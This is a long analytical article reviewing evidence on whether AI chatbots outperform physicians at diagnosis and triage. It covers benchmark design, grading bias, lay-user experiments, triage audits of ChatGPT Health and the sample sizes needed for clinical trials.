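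ChatGPT for Clinicians led the physicians by 15 points, but nearly 11 of those points came with the clinicians' workspace, since GPT-5.4 without it scored 48.1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, level with the physicians, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 36.1, well below them. These results are stronger evidence that one product beat these physicians at this task than that AI in general does. The public doesn't use that product, because OpenAI offers it only to verified professionals.

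OpenAI's June 2026 comparison is closer to ordinary use. Physicians replied to representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then rated 3,500 replies by people and models for accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following, and helpfulness for a health decision. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above the physicians on all five measures. It also found that the model less often missed a warning sign, overlooked a need for referral, or failed to ask for information it needed.

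This design avoids several weaknesses of the earlier tests, because the conversations were meant to be typical and people did the marking. But OpenAI's text doesn't specify how large the margin was or whether the reviewers knew which replies came from a model. Reviewers might have easily recognised even unlabelled chatbot replies by their distinctive style.

### Real patients in an emergency department

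Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) were more careful about this in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They first posted the study as a draft, and *Science* published it in April 2026 without the word "superhuman" in the title. For the most important experiment, they randomly selected patients who had made emergency visits to a Boston hospital over two weeks and been admitted to a ward or intensive care.

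OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced specialists in internal medicine read the same notes from three stages: the nurse's first assessment, the emergency doctor's examination and the admission. At each stage, each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists scored the lists after settling each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including later visits. To hide who had written each list, the researchers reduced it to disease names in ranked order. When asked to guess the source, the graders chose "can't tell" about 84% of the time.

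The published version covers 76 patients. At the nurse's assessment, o1 listed the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 51 patients (67.1%), compared with 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%) for the two physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates. By admission, when everyone had far more information, the figures were 62 for o1 and 60 and 53 for the physicians. As allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, o1's lead over the better physician was by then too small to distinguish from chance. With only 76 patients, the early result is also imprecise, and a rough calculation puts o1's true rate at that stage between 56% and 77%.

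This is still the best evidence of the four. The patients were real, nobody chose their cases for difficulty, and the AI and the doctors worked from the same notes. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation exemplary in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. OpenAI released the model, o1, in December 2024, so it was old by the time of publication, and newer models would probably do better.

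The task was narrow, though. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted in the same collection that o1 gave second opinions and didn't make decisions in real time. Brodeur and colleagues write that emergency decisions often depend more on urgency, where to send the patient and what to do first than on the exact diagnosis. The doctors in the comparison were internists, not emergency physicians. o1 also read notes in which a nurse or doctor had already picked out what mattered. The 58-year-old man with chest pain has to do that himself, and tests with lay users are needed to show whether people can.

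### How much depends on the cases

Microsoft's "four times as accurate" figure depends on how hard the cases were as well as how good its AI was. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* used easier emergency cases, on which physicians reached 92% accuracy, ChatGPT-4 reached 97%, and two other OpenAI models reached 99%. The researchers found no clear evidence that the models were better. Even a perfect AI could have scored only eight percentage points higher than those physicians, so it could not have been four times as accurate.

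Microsoft's set also contains no healthy patients or patients with harmless complaints. The man with chest pain would not appear in it if his pain came from eating too late. An AI could suspect something serious in every patient without lowering its score on these cases, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms. The Boston study has a similar gap because it left out everyone the emergency department sent home.

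Published cases can also be unusually easy to guess. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) fed journal cases to GPT-5 a few words at a time. Given only "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this", the model correctly ranked first a rare brain inflammation often linked to an ovarian tumour. The cases were published after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them, but it may have learned which illnesses tend to go with which patients in teaching cases. The same guess would almost always be wrong for 19-year-old women seen in an emergency department.

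How much this matters depends on the scoring. When GPT-5 was given about 40 words of a case that is typically 1,080 words long, its list of ten diagnoses included the right one 42% of the time, but its first choice was right only 12% of the time. MAI-DxO had to give a single diagnosis, so lucky guessing probably explains only a small part of its score.

To protect their result, Nori and colleagues also kept the 56 newest cases from the developers until the system was final. Most of those cases appeared after the models' training ended. The doctors saw only these 56, while the AI's main figures cover all 304. The AI tended to do better on the newer cases, so this mismatch doesn't exaggerate its advantage.

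HealthBench Professional has a bias in the opposite direction. About a third of its conversations came from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. If a model scored 40 on the hardest tenth of conversations and 65 on the rest, while physicians scored 45 on both, the model would lead by 17.5 points with the conversations in their natural proportions. If the hardest tenth made up 35% of the test, the lead would fall to about 11. Because OpenAI chose cases that were hard for its own models, the test probably understates those models' lead over physicians on typical questions of this kind, and may also understate their lead over rival models.

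### Credit for saying more

Completeness accounts for 39% of HealthBench's criteria and accuracy for 33%. A model can write 600 words in seconds and mention every precaution, while a doctor tends to write the three sentences she thinks the patient needs.

The Boston researchers' most quoted figure, from a separate experiment with five written cases about managing patients, has the same problem. The model scored 89% and physicians with conventional resources scored 34%. Allenlimd examined the scoring sheet for a question about unexplained weight loss. It offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary or wrong tests. An abdominal scan earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food. In another part of the study, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of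 the bowel. The graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top score.

Buckley and colleagues, several of whom worked on the Boston study, found stronger evidence for this criticism. They gave GPT-5 the questions from three of the management cases, but only the opening words of each case. With only the first ten tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it earned at least 80% of the available points on three of five questions. For the weight-loss question, GPT-5 had little information beyond the patient being a 55-year-old woman. Advice that scores 80% before the patient has been described is a general checklist, which may be useful but isn't evidence of good judgement about her.

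Allenlimd also objects that the physicians' scores came from an earlier study. This is less serious than it sounds because the cases were the same, but different graders marked the model's answers and may have been more generous.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of records for patients with acute poisoning, assessed listing possible diagnoses separately from naming the current one. One model, DeepSeek, scored 4.98 out of 5 for its lists, but physicians were significantly better at naming the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to include the right diagnosis in its list but not rank it first.

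Credit for completeness doesn't explain every win. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026), the emergency experiment limited everyone to five diagnoses, and MAI-DxO could give only one. Completeness is also valuable when the missing item is a warning about low blood sugar. The 89% against 34% result is most open to the objection about completeness and deserves much less weight than the emergency results.

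### Who does the marking?

AI graders may favour AI answers, especially those from their own model. In Microsoft's test, o3 graded the diagnoses of a system built on o3. It scored each diagnosis against the published answer on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct because treatment would be largely the same. The company's physicians checked 112 of the grades, half for the AI's diagnoses and half for the doctors'. They disagreed with five, and thought four of those were too strict. So there is little sign that grader bias produced Microsoft's result.

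Buckley and colleagues tested more broadly whether AI models favor their own answers when grading. They assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, which contains 9,217 physician scores of answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models, and had several models score the same answers. On the four tasks where the researchers could check this, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no consistent preference for their own answers.

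The AI graders were unreliable. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini gave an average score of 74% and Claude 57% for the same answers. Claude was harsher than physicians on the journal cases and more lenient on the emergency cases. A harsh grader doesn't bias a comparison if it is equally harsh to both sides, but scores from different graders are hard to compare.

HealthBench's scores changed in this way when Inspect Evals reran the test with a different grader, GPT-4o mini. On a sample of 250 conversations, o3 scored about 0.51, down from the 0.60 OpenAI reported. On the harder conversations, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 0.02 to 0.21 and overtook OpenAI's o1. The small sample explains some of this, and the gap between those two models on the rerun is within the margin of error. A later model, GPT-5.1 from November 2025, scored 0.50, no better than o3.

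Developers influence a result more through the choices they make before marking starts. They pick the cases, the doctors and the rules, and they decide whether to publish. OpenAI has released the HealthBench data, so outsiders can check its scores, and it points to independent evaluations in which its models also rank first. But ranking first among AI models doesn't show that a model beats doctors. Inspect Evals reran only the models, so the physicians' score of 0.13 still comes only from OpenAI's own experiment.

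The Boston study comes mainly from academic hospitals, although one of its researchers works at Microsoft. Buckley and colleagues have since regraded its emergency answers with PrecepTron, a model they trained to grade as the original physicians did. Accuracy again rose from arrival to admission, and they describe o1 as "on par with" the physicians at each stage, a more modest claim than the original study's. This isn't an independent replication, because the two teams overlap, the answers are the same, and PrecepTron was trained to reflect the original physicians' grading preferences. A stronger check would use new patients at another hospital, with new doctors and new graders.

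### Dangerous errors inside a good average

An average rubric score can hide missed emergencies, just as average accuracy can. If a model averaged 0.60 over 1,000 conversations and its score on the ten about heart attacks fell from 0.60 to zero, its overall average would fall only to 0.594.

OpenAI recognised this problem in 2025 and added a test of the worst reply that a model gives. It also released a smaller set of criteria covering 34 critical behaviours on which physicians largely agreed. OpenAI reported that o1 failed 8% of these criteria, but it failed 20% in Inspect Evals' rerun. Since the rerun used another grader and a small sample, neither figure is a dependable estimate of how often the model makes a serious mistake. *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, but a reply that met 29 and failed to recognise a heart attack would still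 score well.

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. If each conversation had one rated response, about 28 failed. The percentage would be the same whether those failures were wrong page references or missed emergencies. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield similarly criticized the Boston emergency results, which don't analyze whether o1's errors were concentrated among, for example, elderly patients or people with unusual symptoms.

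Brodeur and colleagues measured one kind of dangerous error, the failure to consider a "cannot-miss" diagnosis, meaning an illness that could be disastrous to overlook. In 18 teaching cases, an early version of o1 was given only the first description of the patient and included a median of 92% of these diagnoses. This was not significantly better than the physicians or the older GPT-4. With 18 answers from the model and 18 from senior physicians, the experiment was too small to rule out an important difference in either direction.

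## Do people make better decisions when they ask a chatbot?

The main experiment on what people do with a chatbot's advice comes from the University of Oxford. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in a medical scenario and decide what to do. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose between self-care at home, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice.

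Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right action. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions worth considering. Participants got credit if they named at least one of these.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Most participants did two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same questions.

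| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | a little under half | about the same as chatbot users |

The control group's odds of naming a condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of the control group's answers included one. The experiment found no significant difference in the choice of action. Across the study, 43% of these choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

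With 600 answers in each group, the difference between any one chatbot and the control group is uncertain by roughly six percentage points either way, so a chatbot could have slightly improved or worsened people's choices. Bean and colleagues write in a summary on a university website that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The experiment shows this for naming the condition, but not for the decision about care.

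### Where the right answer got lost

When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. In conversation with participants, GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. So in about 26 of every 100 cases, the model could have named a relevant condition but didn't, and in at least another 34, it named one that the participant left out of the final answer.

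Some of the early loss came from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two participants described symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of inconsistency, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The advice to lie down was dangerous even without that detail, given the stiff neck, but a doctor would have asked whether the headache was sudden,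 and the same question from GPT-4o might have prevented the mistake.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's raw complaint and a written-up case the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors could reach the final diagnosis for 66 from the referral letter and their own questions alone. Tests that begin with a written-up case skip most of the work of gathering that information.

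Missing information is a weaker explanation for the later loss. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were right, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The models also made mistakes that might have made participants trust them less. One gave a participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

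In *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* (Science News), Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab, said that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." His explanation fits the results for identifying conditions better than those for choosing what to do. The models alone chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so someone who followed their advice perfectly would still have been wrong in about 44% of cases.

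People with medical training seem to get more from these tools. In a randomised trial with 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students put the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases with a model's help, against 32.4% without it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When their own answer had been wrong, though, they accepted the model's correct advice only 64.3% of the time. Both groups worked on prepared cases, so they didn't have to decide which of their own symptoms to mention.

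### Imaginary illnesses and models from 2024

Participants in the Oxford experiment read about symptoms such as a headache but didn't have them, so they could only look back at the text to answer a new question, while a real patient could answer from experience. Fear might make a real patient follow good advice more readily or make the conversation more confused, so it's hard to guess whether real patients would do better or worse. The scenarios also covered mostly familiar conditions, and the control group could use the National Health Service's website, which is a good free alternative. A chatbot might compare better in a country without such a site.

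A bigger limitation is that all three models are now well out of date, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models and members of the public. The nearest recent study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered chatbots to 5,960 American adults in the Google Health app, but it measured whether people felt prepared for an appointment, not whether they chose the right care.

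Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, which would make the study quick to repeat. They had GPT-4o play the participant and consult each of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results. Their scores were also of little or no use for predicting which scenarios people would find hard. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one, while real people varied much more. A newer model might imitate patients better, but researchers would have to check it against real people before relying on it.

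Models' scores on exam questions were no better a guide to how well their users did. The researchers found 236 questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20% on the matching scenario.

### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

The more recent *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the advice itself, with no lay participants. The researchers began it two days after OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood results. They sent each of the 60 versions to the product 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something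 such as insurance made care hard to get.

Three physicians used guidelines to decide whether each patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. For half of the 60 versions, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. Where only one level was right, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the range and badly at the ends. It was right in 93.0% of replies about patients who needed to see a doctor within weeks. It told 64.8% of those who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but sent none of them to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (51.6%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This is undertriage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs.

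The 64 replies concerned only two illnesses. One was an asthma attack that had lasted 12 hours despite four uses of an inhaler. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that usually follows a lack of insulin. According to the supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues, asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers later added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health told all 128 of those patients to go to the emergency department. Across all six illnesses, the undertriage rate would be 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is a good estimate of how often the product misses emergencies, because each depends on which illnesses the researchers chose.

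A referee of the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues pointed out that its 960 replies amount to far fewer than 960 separate tests, because changing the patient's race or insurance rarely changed the reply.

ChatGPT Health was also inconsistent in showing its banner with a link to a suicide crisis line. The researchers tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again in two versions with 16 variants each. The banner never appeared for 10 of the 14 versions. For a 27-year-old man who had thought about a specific method, it appeared all 16 times when the message described only his symptoms and history, but never when the message added normal test results, which have no bearing on how much danger he is in.

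The banner appeared in 16 of 96 replies (17%) when the person had thought of a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they had not. These counts only weakly support Ramaswamy and colleagues' description of the banner as more reliable for people who had not thought of a method. The stronger finding is that nobody could have predicted when it would appear.

### The same patients in another format

Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. A referee suggested open-ended answers, but the researchers kept the format and acknowledged it as a limitation. OpenAI told Pulse, a news site for British GPs, that the study didn't reflect typical use of the product.

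Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They began with scenarios of their own. One described an asthma attack, which they gave to each of five models 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's emergency recommendations rose from 0 to 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

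An early version of the paper attributed the errors to the format rather than the models' ability. Fraile Navarro and colleagues then ran the 60 original cases through six models, varying the wording separately from the form of the answer, and had to narrow that claim. These are the results for the four emergency cases, which are two versions each of the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis.

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Undertriage |
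|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |

This time, the models scored worse with free text, partly because of how the answers were graded. When asked about ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or couldn't be checked. Two AI graders had to reduce this advice to a single letter for urgency. They were told to ignore backup advice, so they often scored it as "within 24 to 48 hours". Every free-text answer that counted as undertriage got that score. A physician who reviewed a small sample judged the advice on the symptoms-only cases to be appropriate and safe.

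Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the drop from 51.6% to 16.7% with the original prompt does not come from a fair comparison. They used only the basic variant of each case, on which ChatGPT Health had undertriaged one of four. They also tested general models through an API, the connection software developers use, rather than ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health was apparently running on a small model, GPT-5-mini, during the January test, so better models may explain some of the improvement.

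The asthma result held up when the format changed. With only symptoms to go on, the six models recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient in just 7 of 42 replies across all four formats, by the first grader's scores. But the reviewing physician did not agree that the emergency department was the only right answer for this patient, who could still speak in full sentences, though the three physicians in the original study thought it was. Settling that disagreement would take evidence on what happens to such patients, which more tests of chatbots can't provide.

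Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test the crisis banner because it is part of the product, so their replication also doesn't challenge the finding about it. Nobody has shown whether the banner would appear more reliably in an ordinary conversation.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users leave out symptoms, and so would get worse advice than their test suggests. The Oxford transcripts support the claim that users leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask for the missing information, which it was not allowed to do in the original test. Their own test also stopped after one message, and they call for a test in which the patient's replies are written in advance.

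### Asking again, or asking differently

Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain gets one answer rather than an average of many, so consistency matters. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems in early July 2026 and repeated them about ten days later. ChatGPT-5.5 was clinically consistent on 94.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 89.3% and Grok 4.1 on 84.7%. In the first round, ChatGPT recommended care that wasn't urgent enough on 8% of the 50 most dangerous questions, Gemini on 16% and Grok on 22%. The companies might have changed the products between rounds, so some of the inconsistency may not be random, but the cause makes little difference to a user.

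A chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, a simulation with Japanese descriptions of symptoms, found that settings that made the model's answers more repeatable didn't stop it from underestimating the urgency of cases with warning signs.

The wording of a question also affects the answer, though perhaps less than simply asking again does. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments in opposite ways, such as whether a treatment was safe or whether it was dangerous. The evidence was identical, so the conclusions should have matched, but they did so only 72.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the conclusions matched 76.2% of the time, so changing the wording added about four percentage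 points to a 24% disagreement rate. The effect of wording grew when the user kept pressing the same view over several messages. Several of the models were small, and an AI judged whether the conclusions matched, so the rates may not apply to the leading chatbots.

Other people's opinions can have a similar effect. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' cases with two acceptable levels of urgency, a remark from family or friends raised the share of shifted replies from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all the shifted replies were still acceptable. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found a larger problem in Claude Opus when they sent 16 variants of the symptoms-only emergencies. It recommended emergency care for asthma in 7 and for ketoacidosis in 9, while GPT-5.2 recommended it every time.

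A model's replies can also depend on whether a researcher uses the API or the consumer product. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent the same patient questions to GPT-5.3 through the API and through ChatGPT Health, three times each. The medical content differed only slightly more between the two than between repeated answers from either one. But ChatGPT Health invited the user to continue in every reply, compared with 71% of replies through the API, mainly because it more often asked for further information. This behaviour might have helped the Oxford participants, and a test through the API would partly miss it. ChatGPT Health also failed to activate for eight of the 50 questions, all of them about someone else's health.

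### Better advice, same decisions

Only the Oxford experiment measured what members of the public decided about care. The triage and consistency studies measured answer quality, and the Oxford results suggest that better answers don't necessarily lead to better decisions. When the models were tested without users, GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. But people who used either model chose correctly about as often as the control group, to within roughly two points, judging by the published test statistics.

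This might no longer be true. Current products ask more questions, and a chatbot that asked about the missing symptom and then gave one clear instruction could prevent both problems that Bean and colleagues found.

The Oxford participants also only said what they would do. Someone who ticked "ambulance" didn't have to wake anyone or worry about wasting the crew's time, as the 58-year-old man with chest pain would. Testing whether people act on such an intention at two in the morning would require a trial with real patients.

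Repeating the experiment with current chatbots would be much easier. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants £2.25 each, less than £3,000 in total, and collected the data in under eight weeks. A company could run the same experiment before it releases a new model.

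## How large and how long would a clinical trial have to be?

The Oxford experiment could be small and quick because its participants weren't ill and it ended once they had chosen what to do. To find out whether a chatbot leaves people healthier than a doctor would, researchers have to recruit people with real symptoms and wait to see what happens to them. They also need many participants, because most of the outcomes they would compare are rare.

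### Designing the comparison

Suppose a company claims that adults with new chest pain come to less harm if they ask its chatbot than if they ask a general practitioner. Researchers could recruit adults who contact an advice service about chest pain and randomly assign each of them to the chatbot or to a GP on the telephone. The GP should have the usual tools and enough time, or the comparison will unfairly favor the chatbot. The researchers could add a third group whose members do whatever they would have done anyway, such as search the web or wait until morning.

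The researchers fix the endpoint, such as death or a serious complication within 30 days, before anyone joins the trial. If they chose it afterwards, they could pick whichever measure favoured the chatbot. With 20 unrelated measures and no real effect, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level is 64%.

McKinney and colleagues point out that choosing an endpoint involves a trade-off. A hospital visit is easy to attribute to the chatbot's advice, but it is a surrogate for health. Death matters more but has many other causes. Randomisation balances those causes on average, but they still make the chatbot's effect harder to detect. The length of follow-up must also suit the illness. Thirty days might be enough to detect much of the harm from a missed heart attack, but a stomach cancer that the chatbot mistook for indigestion could take a year or more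 to be discovered.

Participants will know whether they talked to a doctor or a chatbot, which may affect what they report about their recovery but can't change whether they are alive. Complications take more judgement to identify than deaths, so a committee of doctors should decide each case from records in which staff have deleted every mention of the chatbot or the GP.

Researchers can't stop people in the GP group from also using ChatGPT. They should still analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, because people who switch may be sicker or more worried than people who don't. But switching makes any real difference between the groups look smaller. Suppose the chatbot would cut complications from 2.0% to 1.6%, and a quarter of the GP group also used it and did as well as the chatbot group. The trial would then compare 1.9% with 1.6%, and would need over 70% more people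 than if nobody had switched.

### Better, or only not much worse?

A superiority trial tests whether one group does better than another. A non-inferiority trial tests whether one group does no worse than another, within a margin that the researchers set in advance. To support the claim that a medical AI is better than doctors, a trial must show superiority.

Both tests use a confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial shows non-inferiority if the whole 95% interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. To show superiority, the whole interval has to lie on the better side of zero. Suppose the margin is 0.4 percentage points, and the chatbot group has 0.1 points fewer complications than the GP group, with an interval from 0.4 fewer to 0.2 more. The chatbot is non-inferior because even 0.2 more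 is within the margin, but the trial hasn't shown that it is better because the interval includes zero. The margin should also be judged against the GPs' complication rate. If that rate is 2.0%, a margin of 0.4 points allows up to four extra complications per 1,000 people, a fifth more than with the GPs.

MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, randomised women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and was followed by 12% fewer interval cancers, which come to light between one screening and the next. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority on interval cancers, and the reduction was not statistically significant. MASAI therefore supports the claim that AI helps radiologists find more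 cancers at screening, but not yet the claim that it prevents interval cancers.

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) treats non-inferiority trials mainly as an option for drugs when a superiority trial isn't feasible. A company could reasonably choose one for a free chatbot available at any hour, which would be useful even if it were only nearly as good as a GP. The company could also plan to test for both non-inferiority and superiority. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* recognises that one trial may have different objectives for the same endpoint.

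### The arithmetic of rare outcomes

Researchers calculate the size of a trial before it starts. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the usual formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group expected to have the bad outcome. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the chatbot and the GPs were equally good, one trial in 20 would wrongly find a difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true difference were as large as expected, four trials in five would detect it.

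Detecting a large difference takes few observations. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* used the formula to plan a comparison of medicines from two kinds of seller, with expected failure rates of 12.3% and 28.2%, and needed only 97 samples from each. But for a fall in complications from 2.0% to 1.6%, the sum in square brackets is about 0.0353 and the squared difference is 0.000016, so the formula gives about 17,300 people in each group.

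| Fall in bad outcomes | People in each group | Bad outcomes expected in the whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 70 |
| 2.0% to 1.6% | 17,300 | 620 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 2,800 |
| 1.0 to 0.8 per 10,000 | 3.5 million | 630 |

Halving the difference a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs. The last row could represent missed emergencies among everyone who asks a chatbot about a symptom. Like the second row, it shows a fall of one fifth, which takes about the same number of bad outcomes to detect. But bad outcomes are 200 times rarer in the last row, so the trial needs about 200 times as many people.

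A non-inferiority trial wouldn't necessarily be smaller. With a margin of 0.4 percentage points and a true rate of 2.0% in both groups, it would need about 19,200 people in each group. If the true rate in the chatbot group were 1.8%, about 8,100 per group would be enough.

Existing trials are far smaller. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found 73 randomised trials of generative AI for medical purposes. They had 24,150 participants in total, with a median of 100 per trial and a maximum of 2,671. A trial of the median size, with 50 people in each of two groups, could reliably detect a fall in bad outcomes from 20% to about 3%, but not a much smaller one. That may be enough to test whether patients understand a leaflet better, but it is far too small to test whether AI reduces deaths.

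Researchers can shrink a trial by recruiting people at higher risk, such as older adults with chest pain. If 1 in 100 participants had a missed emergency instead of 1 in 10,000, detecting a one-fifth reduction in that rate would take about 35,000 people in each group. The result would apply only to people like those in the trial.

Recruitment takes most of the time when follow-up is only 30 days. A hospital network that recruited 50 people a day would need almost two years to enroll the 34,600 people for the second row of the table. The researchers can check the results during the trial and stop early, but each extra check raises the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one. Five checks at the 5% level would raise that risk to about 14%, so the researchers have to plan the checks and set a stricter threshold for each.

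### Randomising doctors instead of patients

When a trial tests an AI that doctors use, a doctor who uses it with half her patients may apply what she learns from it to the other half. Researchers can avoid this by randomising doctors or whole clinics. But patients in the same practice tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* explains.

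To compensate, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per doctor. The ICC (intracluster correlation coefficient) is the share of the variation in outcomes that is between doctors rather than among patients of the same doctor. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an example with 20 people per cluster and an ICC of 0.05, which makes the multiplier 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. That would raise 17,300 patients per group to about 33,800, treated by about 1,700 doctors.

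Each extra patient per doctor reduces the number of doctors needed by less. With 200 patients per doctor, the trial would need about 190,000 patients and 950 doctors per group. It would need at least about 870 doctors per group however many patients each had. An ICC of 0.05 may be too high for rare complications, and at 0.01 the multiplier for 20 patients per doctor would be only 1.19. A trial of a consumer chatbot can mostly avoid the problem by randomising users individually.

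### If nobody in the trial comes to harm

A company might report that no one in its trial died because of bad advice, but this can be weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, if an event happens to none of n people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no events.

*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* used the rule to plan a study of a painkiller that might harm the liver. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. If nobody died in the largest trial that Ko and colleagues found, the true death rate could still be as high as 1 in 890. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 people with no events. A single event would raise the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

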